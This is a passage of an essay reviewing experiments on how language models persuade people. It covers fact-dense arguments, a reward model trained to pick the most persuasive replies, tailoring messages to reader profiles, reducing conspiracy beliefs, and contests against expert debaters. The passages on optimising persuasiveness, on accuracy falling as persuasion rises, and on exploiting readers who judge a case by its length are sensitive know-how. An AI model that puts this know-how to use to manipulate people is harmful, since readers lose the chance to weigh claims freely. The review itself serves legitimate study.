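| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 75 |
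| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 27.8 | 15.4 | 80 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds. The newer version made two and a half times as many claims and was about 50% more persuasive, which fits the view that models persuade with facts. Grok-3 doesn't fit that view, because it made by far the most claims but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

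People's ratings of how much they had learned matched the persuasive effects more closely than the number of claims did, and this was also true when these models used the other strategies. One explanation is that people are moved by information that is new and relevant to them, which a raw count measures poorly. But people gave the ratings after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds may have concluded that they had learned something.

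Hackenburg and colleagues also predicted the number of claims for each combination of model, strategy, training and personal information. That predicted number alone explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between combinations, and 75% among models that had kept their developers' own post-training.

The 44% figure is about differences between conditions, not the share of the persuasion that facts produce. With the plain instruction, models averaged about three claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for 0.9 of the 8.3 points by which the conversations moved people. This arithmetic is rough, since the first few claims may have more effect than later ones. (In the third experiment, going from the plain instruction to the information strategy added 17.5 claims and 2.8 points, or only 0.16 points per claim.) Still, much of the effect must have come from something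 that a count of checkable claims leaves out, and argument is an obvious candidate. For example, "Drivers should pay for the road space they use" gives a reason for the congestion charge but contains nothing to fact-check.

### Training a model to pick persuasive replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether training could make models more persuasive. They used 56,283 persuasive conversations to train a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, a program that scores another model's output. It learned to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive the conversation would turn out to be. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

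This raised the persuasive effect of two open-source Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

The reward model selected replies that contained more facts, although it was not instructed to favour them. The Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation with the reward model than without it. With commercial models in the third experiment, the increases were smaller. Claims rose by 0.3, which was barely distinguishable from chance, and persuasion rose by 0.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as further evidence that information drives persuasion, since methods that increased one tended to increase the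 other.

However, at 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims should add only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain, so the reward model must have been selecting mostly for something other than the number of claims. It may have favored better facts, clearer arguments, or replies that dealt with what the person had just said, all of which would fit the view that models persuade with facts and arguments. It could also have favored a confident tone or flattery. Having people rate the chosen and rejected replies for relevance, tone and quality of argument would help settle this.

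Conversations were more persuasive than single messages. A 200-word message by GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation had an effect 2.9 points larger. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points and the conversation's was 3.6 points larger. A conversation has room for more information and lets the model answer objections, but it also gives the model more chances to charm someone or wear them down. The experiment didn't keep the amount of information equal across the two formats, so any of these could explain the extra effect.

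### Removing the ingredients one at a time

Adding facts to a persuader that already uses some can't show what happens without them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed facts instead. In 2024 the same three researchers had found that a conversation with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory, which most psychologists would have thought very hard to do in a few minutes. They ran the new experiments, with 2,193 American adults, to try to find out why the conversation had this effect.

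Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. A model condensed this into one sentence, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had three rounds of conversation with a model that had been given their rating and reasons. If someone thought the moon landing was a hoax because the flag seemed to fly without any wind, the model could point out that the flag hung from a horizontal rod. Afterward, participants rated the sentence again. The analysis covered people whose first rating was at least 50.

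In the first experiment, 1,290 people talked to GPT-4. The standard version copied the 2024 conversation, and each of the others changed one feature. Average belief before the conversation was about 82.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Informing only | The model's task was to give accurate information, not to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
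| Concise | The model kept its replies as short as it could | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Debate framing | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Disclosed aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| No facts | The model could not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Only the no-facts version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Of the people whose belief started above 50, 16.5% ended below 50 after a standard conversation and 5.7% after one without facts. Two other versions checked how belief was measured. People might have conceded only that their own piece of evidence was wrong, so one version left that evidence out of the sentence they rated, and belief fell by 13.3 points. The other asked for the first rating before people had elaborated on their reasons, and belief fell by 10.3 points.

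Several rival explanations fit the evidence poorly. If people had deferred to the AI because it seemed neutral, learning its aim or expecting a debate should have made them harder to persuade. Warmth doesn't explain the results well either. When GPT-4 had only to inform people, it did far less to build rapport (by 1.4 standard deviations, on another model's ratings of its opening messages), but its effect was not detectably smaller.

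The concise version complicates the link between the number of claims and persuasion. It halved the number of words and cut the claims from 26 per conversation to 18. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the British experiments, belief should have fallen by about 2.5 points less than in the standard version. Instead, it fell by an estimated 2.7 points more, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. Opinions on policy and belief in conspiracies may change in different ways. But Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on having the right counterevidence rather than a large volume of it, and the result for Grok-3 also suggests this.

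### What the no-facts version can show

The other versions had similar results, but with only 127 to 164 participants in each, the study could easily have missed modest differences from the standard version. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. Disclosing the AI's aim lowered the estimate by about 1.8 points, but the data are compatible with a loss of 6. For each version, Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half of the standard effect. That supports their claim that none of the removed features is necessary for a large effect, but several of them could still add two or three points each, which would have been a big difference in the British experiments.

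The no-facts result is much clearer, but the name is misleading because the experiment removed reasoning as well as facts. The instructions forbade "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other appeal to reason. A model could not point out that thousands of people would have had to keep the moon hoax secret for 50 years, an argument that needs hardly any evidence. The ban on reasoning may reconcile this result with the British ones, where models were free to argue and conversations with only two or three checkable claims still moved people by several points. A version that permitted reasoning but banned specific facts would show how much each contributes.

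In the no-facts version, GPT-4 replaced evidence with stories and analogies (1.8 standard deviations more than in the standard version) and appeals to empathy (0.6 more). In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11 and the first responders. Someone who believes that the government murdered those victims may find this insulting. If so, part of the gap of about 7 points comes from what the model added rather than from the missing evidence.

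To separate these influences, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the opening messages for 16 persuasive techniques and grouped the techniques into five families. The table shows how much further belief fell when a message scored one standard deviation higher on a family, with the other families and the version held constant.

| Family of techniques | Extra fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
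| Facts and evidence | 4.9 |
| Sources and experts | 3.2 |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.1 (within the range of chance) |
| Empathy and harms to others | −0.8 (within the range of chance) |
| Stories and metaphors | −1.1 (within the range of chance) |

These figures suggest that the no-facts version was less persuasive mainly because it lacked facts, and only slightly because it had extra stories. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because by this method the shortage of facts and evidence alone should have put the no-facts version 11 points behind, and the whole gap was only 7 points.

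The second row of the table fits the facts view less well. Naming credible sources and expert consensus was associated with almost as much persuasion as presenting evidence, and the difference could be due to chance. Readers may have been deferring to authority. The no-facts version can't rule this out because it removed both the evidence and the expert sources.

When participants explained why their belief had fallen, they mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But people don't always know what changed their minds, and it is more flattering to credit good evidence than a confident tone.

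Belief still fell by 3.8 points without facts, so something else may have had an effect. This experiment had no group that talked about an unrelated subject, but in the second experiment such a group's belief fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting that leaves about 2.4 points, a quarter of the standard effect after the same correction. The true figure could be close to zero or close to 5. The model's opinion may have contributed, because it was instructed to make clear that it thought the theory was false. Hearing that a well-informed source disagrees gives a believer some reason for doubt, even without an argument.

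### One message, and who changed their minds

The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and 903 people. The standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. A single message that addressed the person's stated reasons lowered it by 11.8 points. After allowing for the control group, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). The British messages had about two thirds of the effect of conversation. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a conversation, though the conspiracy message was already tailored to the person's reasons.

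If the ratings are treated as probabilities, the average believer went from odds of about 4 to 1 in favor of the theory to about 2 to 1 after the standard conversation. A Bayesian reasoner would move that far after a single piece of evidence that was twice as likely if the theory were false as if it were true, so this was a cautious response to a conversation full of counterevidence. Responses varied widely, and 23% of those who started above 50 ended below it.

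The effect was larger among people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust beforehand. The effect was 10.7 points for people one standard deviation below average in trust and 17.4 points for people one standard deviation above. The researchers conclude that trust may help modestly but isn't necessary. An effect more than 60% larger seems more than modest, although the second experiment alone showed no clear link between trust and the size of the effect. The difference could arise because people who trust AI defer to it without thinking, or because they are more likely to believe the facts it presents and so can weigh them as evidence.

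The researchers also measured actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise one's beliefs when the evidence changes. If people respond to evidence, those who score higher should move further. Among 623 participants from 2024, each additional standard deviation was associated with 3.7 more points of movement, and people one standard deviation below average still moved by 12.2 points. This matches the earlier finding that models were more persuasive with people who enjoy thinking. The support is weak because participants answered the questions about 12 days after the conversation, and one of the two statistical tests gave barely more support for a link than for no link.

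A more puzzling result is that people who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. New information should have had less effect on them. They may have heard many arguments without hearing the ones the model used. The questionnaire measured exposure to counterarguments in general, so it can't confirm this.

Conspiracy theories are also easier to argue against with facts, because the evidence against most of them is strong. A model that aims only to inform will therefore end up arguing against them. On a congestion charge or a tax, each side has facts to cite. The British experiments used positions from both left and right, and information still worked best. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers lost much of their persuasiveness when they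 could not use factual claims.

### Whether this is good news

The psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) responded to the *Science* experiments and the election experiments in *Language models are persuasive*, written before *Just the Facts* appeared. He argues that models have no "Words of Power" that unlock people's minds. In his view, they cite evidence and make arguments, as people do, and backing up a relevant claim matters more than the tricks psychologists have studied. He thinks the results reflect well on human reason, and that the main novelty is that software can now hold persuasive conversations at scale, when each one used to require a person.

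Stafford also describes a pessimistic version. If facts persuade, political camps will compete to find facts that suit them, invent the ones they can't find, and try to control the institutions that produce facts. He thinks this already happens but expects it to have limits, because people hear from more than one side, and if models start to spread lies, they will lose people's trust and their influence. He compares models with books, which have always been able to carry lies without giving authors control over their readers.

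People who trusted AI less did change their views less, which supports part of this. But the correction he describes depends on people noticing when a model misleads them. In the British experiments, claims tended to become less accurate as models became more persuasive, and even accurate claims can mislead by omission. Using the information strategy, the newer GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, or roughly one every 20 seconds in a conversation of average length. That leaves a reader little time to check any of them.

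## How much knowing the reader adds to an argument

If models persuade by exploiting an individual reader's psychology, a model should be more persuasive when it has information about the reader. In a fair test, the same model writes two messages under nearly the same instructions and uses a profile of the reader for only one of them.

### Tailored and generic messages from the same model

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports such a test with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote 200-word political messages for them during a survey, except for a control group that read nothing. Some people got a generic message. For others, the researchers gave GPT-4 between one and nine facts about the reader, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 had to use these facts to choose its arguments, tone and style, without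 mentioning them. Another group got messages tailored to false facts about them.

The table shows each version's persuasive effect in percentage points.

| Subject | Generic | Tailored | Tailored to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
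| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages were 1.4 points less persuasive than the generic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The published p-value implies that the data are compatible with effects from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8. On China and NATO, the loss was statistically significant. Tailored messages were more persuasive only on digital privacy, and there the messages tailored to the wrong person were just as persuasive, so a good fit with the reader can't explain the advantage.

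Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't clearly help either. Each extra fact was associated with a 0.13-point increase in persuasion, which could have been due to chance. Even if that increase is real, messages based on nine facts would still have been less persuasive than generic ones.

The researchers suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a group believes, or treat everyone in the group as if they held the most common opinion. For example, a message for a 60-year-old religious Republican might focus on faith and patriotism and leave out the argument about cost that would have convinced him.

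Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers who had tested iPhone advertisements for different personalities, objected in a letter to the journal. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) summarizes their two main objections. One was that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough. The other was that "simple sociodemographics" cannot match a rich psychological profile, so a null result was to be expected.

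Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the personalization was slight. People who read a message tailored to them were only about 4 percentage points more likely than other readers to say it would best persuade someone somewhat like themselves. But the tailoring must have changed the messages substantially, because those written for the wrong person had only half the effect of generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts rejected the point about profiles, replying that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political opinions and that campaigns can obtain such data, unlike personality scores. They also denied having concluded that tailoring can't work, and had said earlier that future models might do better.

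*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports a similar result from two experiments with 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. Its profile of the reader was longer and included income, marital status and home city. Generic and tailored messages were about equally persuasive. The researchers estimate that they would have detected a difference of more than about 1.5 points. But the messages moved people by only 2.5 to 4 points, so tailoring could have added a third to their effect undetected.

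The same researchers also checked how the profile affected the text. When they used software to map the messages by similarity, the tailored ones formed a separate cluster from the generic ones. They then had GPT-4o summarize each message's main argument in one sentence, and the summaries of tailored and generic messages overlapped almost completely. The profile had changed GPT-4's presentation much more than its main arguments. If tailoring works mainly by finding the argument that a reader cares about, as in the congestion-charge message for a conservative, it had little chance to work in these messages.

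### What a wrong profile costs

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, that tested tailoring with real money. Each participant saw six short social-media posts on one page, each appealing for a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone very different. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post meant for a young, left-wing woman with no religion. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

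In the first experiment, posts tailored to the reader raised no more money than generic ones, and posts tailored to someone else raised less. In the second, posts tailored to the reader received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts tailored to someone else. The difference between posts tailored to the reader and generic ones was about a quarter of a cent.

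Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were ordinary Americans addressing people like themselves. The writers in the first experiment had training in behavioural science but had to write for many different groups. The difference in writers can't explain the results for GPT-4.5, whose posts were the same in both experiments. For those posts, the gain from tailoring was far from statistically significant in the first experiment and just short of significance in the second, so the two results may differ mostly by chance. Because participants divided a fixed sum among posts they saw side by side, neither experiment shows whether tailoring makes people give more in total.

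The harm from using a wrong profile is clearest in people's ratings of GPT-4.5's posts. In the second experiment, generic posts averaged 4.94 on a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, tailored posts 4.93, and posts meant for someone else 4.55. Likes and dislikes followed the same pattern, as did both measures in the first experiment.

Knowing the reader added nothing, and the clear difference of 0.38 points between the matched and mismatched posts came entirely from the harm of using a wrong profile. A researcher who compared only those two groups might have mistakenly concluded that tailoring works.

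GPT-4's messages about NATO are a more extreme case. The matched messages had an effect of 5.62 points, nearly six times the 0.96-point effect of the mismatched ones. But both were less persuasive than the generic messages, by 2.75 and 7.41 points respectively. Without the generic messages for comparison, matching would have appeared to add 4.66 points.

The same wrong profiles did not significantly change the ratings of the human-written posts. GPT-4.5 may have adapted its posts more thoroughly, which would make its mistakes more obvious. A charity that used GPT-4.5 with unreliable data could easily do worse than one that knew nothing about its donors.

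### A profile in a conversation

In their British experiments with 707 political positions, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of giving a model information about the person it was talking to. The simplest was to add the person's initial rating and written reasons to the model's instructions. They also trained the model on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine more facts, such as party, trust in AI and how important the issue was to the person. Finally, they gave all this information to the reward model that chose among the persuading model's draft replies.

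Averaged over the three methods, information about the person added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect of an average conversation. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The experiments were so large that even this small gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiments on GPT-4's single messages were too small to detect a gain of this size, so their results are compatible with it.

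Besides traits, these profiles contained the person's written reasons, which a model needs for reason tailoring. Yet having those reasons in advance added little. One likely explanation is that the model without a profile soon caught up by reading and answering what the person typed, over an average of seven turns. The gain of 0.43 points therefore measures what a profile adds to a conversation. It does not measure how much less persuasive a model would be if it couldn't respond to the reader at all.

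Researchers could measure the value of reason tailoring by showing some participants replies that the model had written to somebody else with the same opinion. None of these experiments did that. The advantage of conversations over single messages doesn't measure this value, because reason tailoring is only one possible cause of that advantage.

For each reply, the reward model chose among 12 or 20 drafts that all followed the same persuasive strategy, so the test could not show whether it helps to give stories to one reader and statistics to another. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* can't show this either, because GPT-4 had the participant's profile in every persuasive conversation, which leaves none without it for comparison.

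### Why some studies found larger gains

The more positive studies got different results partly because of what they compared. Matz and colleagues asked people to choose between advertisements aimed at opposite personalities, and Simchon and colleagues compared better-matched political advertisements with worse-matched ones. In both designs, the measured benefit of a good match includes the harm done by a bad one.

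Much of the positive evidence also consists of people's ratings of messages, which don't reliably predict the messages' effects. In the two donation experiments, how persuasive people found a post correlated with how much they gave at only .34 and .38. Ratings can overstate or understate a message's effect. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's tailored posts got the same ratings as its generic ones but may have raised slightly more money.

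Products may leave more room for tailoring than policies do. An advertiser can lead with a phone's camera for one buyer and its battery for another without weakening the case for the phone. The case for sanctions on China may depend on one or two reasons that convince almost everyone, and a message that replaces them with more personal ones loses its strongest points. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared one model's tailored messages with generic ones for both products and policies.

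Teeny and Matz favour a different explanation, that psychological profiles work better than demographic ones. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, provide some evidence against this. They asked 90 people to describe five moments from the previous week, including their mood and what was stopping them from exercising. Several versions of ChatGPT-4o then wrote messages for those moments to encourage exercise. Half the versions were also given the person's scores on the five main personality traits. People did not rate individual messages any higher when the model had their scores, even though personality matching has usually done well on ratings. But the study was small, and the versions without personality scores already had a lot of information about the person's situation.

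These differences don't explain the apparently large gain from giving GPT-4 a profile in the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. That experiment also tested GPT-4 without a profile, measured opinions and used only demographic facts. The experiment was small, so chance is the simplest explanation. The debate format may also have made the profile unusually useful. The researchers randomly assigned participants a side to argue, so what they wrote may have revealed little about their own reasons, and the profile may have been GPT-4's best guide to them.

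Tailoring also seems to add much less to models' arguments than to human-written messages. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the gain of 0.43 points in the British conversations is about 0.02 standard deviations. The meta-analyses of human-written messages found gains of about 0.15 standard deviations for tailored health leaflets and 0.35 for messages matched to people's motives. But a leaflet can't answer questions, so tailoring it adds some of what a conversation already provides. Tappin and colleagues also found a larger gain from targeting political advertisements, but they had first tested which advertisements worked on which people, whereas GPT-4 tailored its arguments without such test results.

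In the donation experiments, people got a better response when they tailored their posts, but GPT-4.5 did not. However, the human writers had more room to improve. In the second experiment, on a scale from −1 (everyone dislikes the post) to 1 (everyone likes it), their tailored posts averaged 0.43 and GPT-4.5's generic posts averaged 0.65.

### How much readers differ

In their later comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues examined whether the models' advantage depended on the person they were talking to. They divided participants into 49 overlapping subgroups based on 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The models were significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of the subgroups, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. Their lead varied about as much between the ten policy issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points.

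After allowing for the number of tests, only two characteristics clearly affected the size of the lead. One was the person's initial opinion. The lead was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have little room to move. Of those who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

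The other characteristic was knowledge of the issue. The lead was 7.0 points for people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points for those at the 75th. We would expect this if models persuade with facts, because people who know little about a subject will hear more that is new to them.

Such consistent results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can persuade only psychologically susceptible people. But they show only how much more persuasive the models were than humans. A trait that makes someone easier for anybody to persuade could make both more persuasive without changing the gap. The researchers also told the models to rely on information with everyone, so the results don't show how persuasive a model could be if it looked for each person's weaknesses.

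There is little sign that tailoring works much better on some groups than others. In the experiment with GPT-4's political messages, people aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did. The researchers found no such differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion.

### What a long memory could change

None of the profiles in these experiments recorded a person's fears, family troubles or the arguments that had changed their mind before. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations could have all of this information. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* quotes Teeny as saying that AI has allowed "the industrialization of influence", because it could tailor a message as precisely as a seller who knew everything about the customer.

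Remembering past conversations would probably add little to a chatbot's argument when a short conversation already reveals what it needs, such as a person's objections to a policy. It could matter more for identifying what a particular person is susceptible to. A mother may never mention her son's asthma in a ten-minute chat about a congestion charge, but she may well have asked the same chatbot about his inhaler months earlier.

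Memory could also let a model learn by trial and error what works on one person, but this would be slow unless people differ greatly in what persuades them. Suppose a chatbot is testing whether stories or statistics work better on a particular user, and the shifts in her opinion vary between conversations for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the better approach is 2 points more effective, the chatbot would need about 880 conversations with each approach to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it is 20 points more effective, nine conversations with each would be enough. The chatbot could learn faster by combining data from similar users, but it would then be learning about a type of person, much as the reward model did in the British experiments.

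The study of exercise messages hints that the effect of tailoring could build up over time. People who received a larger share of messages informed by their personality rated the messages overall as more personalized and appropriate, even though no single message benefited. Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport may grow with repeated contact. However, people rated all the messages in one session, not over months of use. The shares also differed because each version of the model determined when to send a message, so people with larger shares may simply have described different situations.

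None of these experiments gave a model a long history with the person it was trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of AI persuasion. To test what memory adds, researchers could recruit people who have used a chatbot for months, switch off its memory for a randomly chosen half, and then have it argue for a position they have never discussed with it.

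## Whether readers weigh the claims or respond to their number

Models that give more facts tend to be more persuasive. Readers may be weighing those facts, or they may only notice that there are a lot of them and conclude that the case must be strong. If they are only noticing the number, then giving many facts is itself a way to exploit their psychology. It would work on most readers even if the model had no profile of them and the facts weren't good.

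Some of the best evidence comes from contests between models and skilled people. Hölbling and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between older models and humans. Newer models have beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the researchers who showed this then handicapped the models to learn why.

### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a partner who argued for it. The partner was either a human or one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. All the models used the information strategy, which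 had worked best in the earlier *Science* experiments.

The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on the ten positions everyone would argue for, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations during their careers. The best performers across these three groups could win up to £1,000.

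| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | Models' lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models' effect was about 13 points. These leads compare each human group with the models' average across three experiments. The debaters were 6.0 points behind the models in their own experiment.

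Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human in the first two experiments, and even the best, a debater, reached only 9.9 points, 4 points below the models. The setup favored the models in some ways. Humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and everyone was talking to a stranger. A doctor or a friend might do better with someone who already trusts them.

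### Slowing the models down

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. They gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how much each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the models.

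The researchers then limited the length and speed of the models' replies, which had been more than five times as long as the debaters' and had arrived almost at once. Under these limits, replies averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds to appear, close to the debaters' figures. The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The models lost 4.2 points under the limits, and their claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

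This is good evidence that speed and length give models their advantage, because participants were randomly assigned to talk to a constrained model or an unconstrained one. It is weaker evidence about the claims, since the constraint changed the delay, the number of words and the number of claims at once. A minute and a half between messages also gives people time to think of objections, which could reduce persuasion even if the claims stayed the same.

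People's ratings of their partner suggest that the main thing lost when the models were constrained was information. Ratings of how strong the models' arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6 or 7. The constrained models also seemed more human. As in the *Science* experiments, though, people may have rated their partner differently because they had changed their minds, rather than the other way round.

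Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with models. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and the fit was about as close for humans alone and for models alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But 13 averages is a small sample, and anything that tends to rise with the number of claims, such as detail or apparent expertise, would fit nearly as well.

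More claims also brought diminishing returns. The constrained models made two thirds fewer claims but lost less than a third of their effect, or 0.17 points per missing claim, well below the 0.30 points per claim in the *Science* experiments. The figures fit a pattern in which each doubling of the number of claims adds a similar amount, here about 2.6 points.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

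Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the number of claims predicts persuasion, and say that their data can't distinguish between them.

The simplest explanation is that each claim gives readers another reason to agree. Someone who reads that a congestion charge cut traffic in one city, cleaned the air in a second and sped up buses in a third has three reasons to support it, and a fourth would persuade them a little more. If so, strong claims should persuade people more than weak ones, but even a weak claim should help slightly.

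A long list may also persuade because it is more likely to include the one claim that matters to a particular reader. Suppose a resident opposes the charge only because night-shift nurses would have to pay. She may be unmoved by thirty claims about air quality but won over by one about the charge ending at 7 p.m. If each claim has a 5% chance of being the right one for a given reader, 12 claims will include it 46% of the time and 37 claims 85% of the time. Under this explanation, a large number of claims substitutes for knowing the reader, since a model that already knew her objection would need only one.

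Under both of these explanations, readers weigh what they are told. The third explanation is that the number of claims itself persuades them. According to Wood and colleagues, people may learn the rule that "length implies strength" if the strong arguments they have met were usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones. A reader who follows this rule doesn't have to remember or even understand any particular claim. If this explanation is right, weak claims should work about as well as strong ones, and the effect should be largest among people who have little interest in the subject.

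Judging a case by its number of claims makes some sense when a person wrote it. Finding 37 facts in favour of a bad policy takes a lot of work, so a long list is some evidence that the policy is good. A language model can produce 37 claims for either side in a few minutes, so the length of its case is very little evidence of the merits, and a reader who still relies on length is easy to exploit.

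Diminishing returns are consistent with all three explanations, so they don't help to decide between them. If readers weigh the claims, a model that leads with its best facts will have weaker ones left for later. If persuasion depends on finding the right claim for a reader, the model can only find it once. If readers respond to the number of claims, hardly anyone notices the difference between 30 and 40.

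### Experiments on the number of arguments

Petty and Cacioppo tested the shortcut in 1984 with another proposal for a compulsory university exam. Students read an editorial supporting the exam that gave either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Some students thought the exam might start the next year, and others thought it was ten years away. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) gives examples of the arguments. A strong one was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exam. A weak one was that examining graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

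The table shows the effect of giving nine arguments instead of three, as Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, summarizes it.

| When the exam would come | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
| In ten years | More persuasive | More persuasive |

Students with nothing at stake apparently responded to the number of arguments, since nine weak ones persuaded them more than three strong ones. Students who might have to sit the exam weighed the arguments, so a longer list of weak ones put them off.

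Both kinds of reader were persuaded more when there were more strong arguments. Most of a model's claims probably look strong to someone who can't check them, so the theory predicts the link between the number of claims and persuasion whether people are thinking hard or hardly at all. To find out which they are doing, researchers would need to vary the quality of a model's claims while keeping the number fixed, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not do.

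Other experiments make the shortcut look less dependable than the 1984 result suggests. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) tested how people responded to two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable writer. Those who expected to discuss the subject later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the writer's likeability made no difference. Those who didn't expect a discussion were influenced by likeability but not by the number of arguments. If the number were a cue for people who aren't thinking carefully, it should have affected this group most. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* later compared three and nine arguments of moderate quality. Students in the involved group could vote on their own exam questions. Neither involvement nor the number of arguments had a significant overall effect.

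A long list of reasons can also be less persuasive than a short one. Weaver and colleagues took real public-information campaigns that gave ten reasons for doing something and cut each list to the best two or three. Thirty-four smokers rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 out of 7 after reading the two strongest reasons from an American government list, and at 3.9 after reading all ten. The omitted reasons included better-smelling clothes, a valid reason to quit but a minor one compared with a heart attack. Students were also more inclined to vote after reading three reasons than ten. The researchers conclude that readers average the reasons, so a minor one weakens the overall case, whereas people who write such lists assume that readers add them up.

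In their experiment on exercise, only people high in need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking) were significantly more persuaded by the short list. People low in it leaned slightly the other way, but not significantly. That fits Petty and Cacioppo's theory. However, the samples were small, and several differences only just reached statistical significance.

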